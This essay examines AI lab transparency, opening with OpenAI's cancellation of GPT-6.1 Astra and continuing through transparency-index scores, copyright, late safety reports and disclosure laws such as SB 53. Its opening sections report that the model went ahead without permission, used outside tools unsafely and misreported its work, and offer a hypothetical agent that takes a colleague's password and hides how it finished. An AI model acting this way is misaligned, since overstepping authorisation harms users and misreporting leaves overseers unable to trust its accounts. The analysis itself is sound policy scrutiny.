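On 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" or in how it told users about its work (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when that might be unsafe, and misreported what it had or had not done.

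Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to update a sales report, and the agent can't open one of the files it needs. If it stays within its authorised scope, it stops and asks for access. If it goes beyond that scope, it might find a colleague's password, open the file and finish the report. If it then tells the manager only that the report is ready, she has no reason to check how it got the figures.

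Restricting the model to vetted users would not solve this problem, because the manager has done nothing wrong. A developer can instead add monitoring that stops the agent, remove the fault through training, or withhold the model from customers. Cancelling the release for everyone therefore fits OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra better than a tiered release would have.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persist when a task gets difficult. According to Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the Journal's article, GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", in OpenAI's term, and better than earlier models at finishing demanding work without help. But a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also treat a missing permission as an obstacle. So the fault seems closely connected to the persistence that would have made the model valuable to businesses.

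Outsiders could verify very little of this. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that CNBC confirmed the decision, but the description of the faults came from OpenAI. Jain's published remarks contain no test scores and do not define the bar. AISI's published findings concerned GPT-6 Astra, so they could not show whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse. OpenAI said the September incident that led it to pause the training of its most capable models involved a different model, so that incident could not serve as a check either. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation.

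### What the cancellation cost

The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which held its annual developer conference the next day and had introduced new models there in earlier years. It was also competing with Anthropic for business customers. Shelving a finished or nearly finished model under those conditions is some evidence that OpenAI took the test results seriously.

But the company gave up much less than it would have by withholding its only leading model. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and at about the same time OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports a 20 per cent price cut for GPT-6.2 Astra, which implies that GPT-6 Astra had cost $10 and $50. Customers could therefore keep using the strongest model on sale or buy a new one at a fifth of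 the price.

The gap was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. Its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better model than they would have if GPT-6.1 Astra had launched in October.

OpenAI had reasons besides safety to cancel. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and a serious accident at a customer's office could have led to lawsuits. Governments were also putting pressure on the company after the summer's incidents. Explaining the decision, a spokesperson told the Journal that people want to know AI is developed safely, and that this starts with what companies do. Cancelling one version was a moderate sacrifice that supported this message. These motives are compatible with the stated reason, since the same faults would have harmed users, OpenAI's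 reputation and its sales.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol despite a fault resembling one of the two for which it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, raising the question of whether it treated the models consistently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes system card passages reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that both new models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause.

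GPT-6.2 Astra may have had a milder version of the fault, or may have stayed within its authorised scope well enough to pass overall. OpenAI may instead have accepted in November what it had rejected in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. OpenAI could help readers tell these explanations apart by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, which would show whether the new model was safer without revealing how to build either one.

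### Mathematics from an unreleased model

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a different model, which it had neither released nor named. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the model was behind OpenAI's September claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. OpenAI had also said in September that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't list them, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim.

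The October release answered much of that complaint, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it. OpenAI included many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step. Within a day it had withdrawn three manuscripts after someone identified a sign error, and it revised 14 others (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at that stage. Mathematicians had to check the rest themselves, and even a verified proof may repeat a known result.

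OpenAI's claims about the model are harder to test than its claims about the mathematics. OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 per cent of the problems. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment to confirm the rate or the thinking time because OpenAI withheld both the model and the prompts, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. Meta had just announced that mathematicians had solved five open problems with Muse Spark through its ordinary chat window, a method other users could at least try.

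OpenAI gave little explanation for withholding the model and didn't name a threat. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. A model this good at long chains of reasoning might also be good at finding software flaws, which would justify careful testing, but OpenAI did not publish evidence of that with the manuscripts. The model might equally have been unfinished or too expensive to offer widely. Withholding the prompts is even harder to justify on safety grounds, since a request to prove a theorem is of no obvious use to an attacker. The prompts could help a competitor reproduce the results, and would help mathematicians see how much guidance the model needed.

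OpenAI had earlier published results from models it had not yet released. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, notes that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture in May. Such announcements let a company show its strength while it prepares a product, so a delay alone is not a sign of unusual caution. In October, an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton advised OpenAI on how to publish the manuscripts. The group did not endorse the results or verify OpenAI's reason for keeping the model private.

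## What labs disclose overall and what the law lets them redact

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's misbehaviour in detail but includes almost nothing about how OpenAI built it. Asking many companies the same questions shows whether they withhold the same information, and whether that information could do harm.

### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they tell the public about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products build on. The first edition, described in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. The 32 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 cover the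 model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and 35 "downstream" indicators cover its distribution and use.

Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. The researchers send each company its scores before publication, and the company can contest them. Eight of the ten companies did so in 2023. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 companies clarified or corrected an average of about 19 indicators each and gained almost 10 points by doing so. A company therefore can't easily complain that the researchers overlooked something it had published.

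The score measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true or important. In the 2025 edition, a chart of the company's staff structure counts as much as a safety test. The index also gives no credit for what a company tells governments or auditors in confidence, so a lab that shared its dangerous findings only with a safety institute would get the same score as one that shared them with nobody.

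### Three editions

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the index's second edition, reports a sharp rise in the companies' average score. The third edition, by Wan and colleagues, reports an almost equally large fall in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
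| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Best large area | Basic facts about the model (63%) | Abilities and basic facts (89% each) | Safeguards for people building on the model (75%) |
| Worst large area | Effects on society (11%) | Effects on society (15%) | Properties of the training data (15%) |

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include information the companies had not published before. This new information added about 14 points to the average score. OpenAI did not use its submission to fill the gaps in the GPT-4 report. It gained only one point, for explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting generated text because the tool was inaccurate.

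In 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became stricter, so Meta's loss of 29 points doesn't mean that it stopped disclosing 29 facts. Seven companies submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's disclosures themselves. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also warns that the fall in scores should be interpreted with care because the criteria changed.

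Rankings within a single year are better evidence, because every company faces the same questions. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and fewer companies described the stages of training.

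### Danger or cost?

In the 2025 results, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about their models' environmental impact, and none of the 13 said how far their training data overlapped with the tests used to score their models. Attackers would have little use for either, so withholding them doesn't fit with misuse being the companies' main worry. Disclosing the overlap could, however, embarrass a company whose model had been trained on the test answers.

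Companies were more forthcoming about some subjects that do interest attackers. The best-scoring area includes defences against people who try to manipulate a model. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft, although those two had cited security as a reason for silence on other indicators. The index requires only a general description of these protections, which doesn't help an attacker much. But companies could describe their training data in equally general terms.

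As with the GPT-4 report, acceleration risk explains the pattern better than misuse does. It could also explain some of the missing energy data, since a rival could estimate the size of a training run from the electricity it used. Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most computing power were the least open about it. IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed all the computing information the index covers, but they are weak counterexamples. Writer's 2024 model took about 8.2 × 10²³ operations to train, less than 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, so publishing that figure would hardly help a leading lab move faster.

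Companies' own explanations give more weight to legal, commercial and practical obstacles than to safety. When Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2024 why companies had left indicators blank, some cited legal risk as the reason for withholding information about training data, and trade secrets as the reason for withholding details of the model. Others said they didn't have the information, or needed lawyers, engineers and executives to approve its release. The researchers offer these reasons as examples, so some companies may have mentioned safety too.

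Commercial interests can also favour openness. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers want to know what is in a model before the business buys it. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy. The same interests may explain why 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities but only four published tests of the risks at release, since good ability scores attract customers and a published risk can help someone who later sues. Some risk results contain hazardous details, but the four companies that published theirs found ways to deal with that.

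There is some evidence of how much it is worth to keep model weights secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites research showing that customers can use open-weight models for 70 to 90 per cent less than closed models of equal ability. The paper itself examines how interest rates on US government bonds moved in the 15 trading days before and after 23 open and 24 closed AI releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Whether the weights were open predicted the movement better than the model's performance did.

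This suggests that investors expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently, but not that secrecy makes a lab richer. Bond rates reflect expectations about growth and borrowing in general, and other news may have coincided with the releases. Share prices would be more direct evidence, and the shares of American technology companies closely tied to AI may have done worse around open releases, but those results were too noisy to rely on. The study also sorted models by whether their weights were public, so it can't show what a company gains by hiding its training data.

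### Training data and copyright

Labs have two reasonable safety arguments for keeping training data private. The data may contain people's private details or illegal images, which publication would spread further. Also, as with GPT-4, a list of the sites a lab collects data from would help anyone trying to plant false text there. These arguments apply to the files themselves or to a complete list of sites, but they don't justify refusing to say what share of the data is books or whether the developer paid for them.

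Copyright law gives companies a reason to withhold the sources of their training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Its liability therefore depended largely on where it had obtained the copies, which a list of sources would reveal.

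Meta had already seen how plaintiffs could use such a list. Its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, among its sources. Authors quoted the paper when they sued Meta on 7 July that year in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 without naming its sources. Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper by then, so this lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the change by itself, but Meta's lawyers could have foreseen a lawsuit. In 2025 the judge ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use.

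The index results are consistent with this fear. In 2023 no company scored a point for stating the copyright or licence status of its data. In 2024 the score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20 to 7 per cent, while scores rose in every other area. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low score to the legal risk of disclosing data that may contain copyrighted work, private information or child abuse images.

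Legal risk doesn't explain everything, because companies are just as quiet about data they have paid for, even though a licence removes much of the copyright risk. News organisations have reported many licensing deals, but in 2025 only IBM named its main licensed sources. Some contracts may forbid a developer to name the seller, but the researchers generally gave the point to a company that clearly explained such a restriction. Competition is a more likely reason, since rivals could learn from the list which data was worth buying.

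Developers that publish their models' weights also withhold information about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. As with Llama 2, preventing misuse is unlikely to be the reason for withholding it.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 required items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. A developer could answer that its data includes copyrighted text from the public web. That is true of nearly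 every large language model, so an author couldn't learn from it whether the developer used her book.

Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the law three days before it took effect. According to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, xAI objected on commercial grounds, arguing that the law would force companies to disclose proprietary datasets. Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* predicts that the disclosures will make it easier to tell whether AI systems infringe other people's rights, and that this will significantly affect lawsuits already under way.

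### Safety reports that came late

Safety is an even weaker reason to withhold a document when that document is a safety report. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card a week later. Google published a six-page card later that month.

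Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish safety tests, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing for every major public model more powerful than those that existed then. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

These promises already let companies withhold dangerous details. In the White House text, companies promised to publish tests of dangerous abilities only as far as they responsibly could. At Seoul, companies could hold back information that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but were still supposed to share more detail with their home governments. Google could have published a card on launch day and left out anything hazardous. In its statement to Fortune, Google didn't claim either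 exception or answer whether the British or American safety institutes had tested the model.

A delay is also hard to justify on safety grounds because the model was already in use. A test result that would help an attacker in March would probably still help one in April, but a warning about the model's faults is most useful on the first day. The distinction between a preview and a full release, which Google might have used as a defence, matters little to somebody relying on the model's answers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the growing pressure on companies to be fast and first. Google DeepMind's embargo on research papers at least protected methods that rivals could copy, whereas a list of a model's limitations would have given them much less.

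OpenAI also published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launching it. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies couldn't keep their voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to set requirements the companies couldn't avoid.

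### What the law lets a developer remove

California introduced such requirements with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their safety assessments in the report. A company that launches a covered model in California without a report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now be breaking the law.

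SB 53 allows redactions "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction in the published document, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the redacted information for five years.

The law lets companies redact trade secrets, so they don't have to present a commercial secret as a danger to the public. Readers would learn a good deal if developers gave a reason for each redaction. Suppose a framework leaves out the name of a testing contractor and the score at which a model counts as a biological threat. If the developer labeled the name a trade secret and the score a matter of public safety, readers could judge each claim. If it cited both grounds for both omissions, readers couldn't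 tell which reason applied to which, as with the sentence in the GPT-4 report that cited competition and safety together.

Outsiders have little power to check the reasons for a redaction. The state's attorney general can sue over a bad one, but members of the public can't. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks every three months, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. That summary is confidential, and it isn't an unredacted copy of the published documents. Employees may be the best check, because the law protects those who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue over retaliation.

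Two system cards from 2026 show that whether a lab must justify an omission depends on what the law requires it to publish. From the Claude Mythos Preview card, with its "research-sensitive" staff interviews, readers learned what was missing, roughly why, and that someone outside the company had seen it, whether or not Anthropic was following SB 53. The GPT-6 Astra card gives no reason for its gaps. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's size, computing power or data sources, so leaving them out isn't a redaction and needs no justification under that law. AB 2013 does require a summary of the data sources, but a developer can publish it separately from the system card.

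Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law, SB 53, with those of New York and Illinois. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the way California applies SB 53 to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no redactions under it to examine yet. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees and customers, and information that other laws keep confidential. It also let the attorney general ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required, which would have made a false claim of danger much easier to catch than under California's law. But before the Act became final, the governor and legislators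 agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Under its AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents describing a general-purpose model's architecture, parameter count and training data, and the computing power used to train it. These are largely the facts that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. The office must protect trade secrets, so a developer can't refuse its request on the grounds that publication would help rivals. The public gets a summary of the training data, and the Act's preamble says this summary should take account of trade secrets and confidential business information.

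A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office full reports on the most serious risks of their models. They publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California law, the code doesn't require developers to explain each removal publicly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta did not, but the Act still applies to its models in Europe. Wan and colleagues thought the code had come too late to affect the 2025 scores, and penalties under these parts of the Act began only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can compare a full report with its public summary and check whether a passage removed for safety was really dangerous, but readers of the summary have to trust it to do so.
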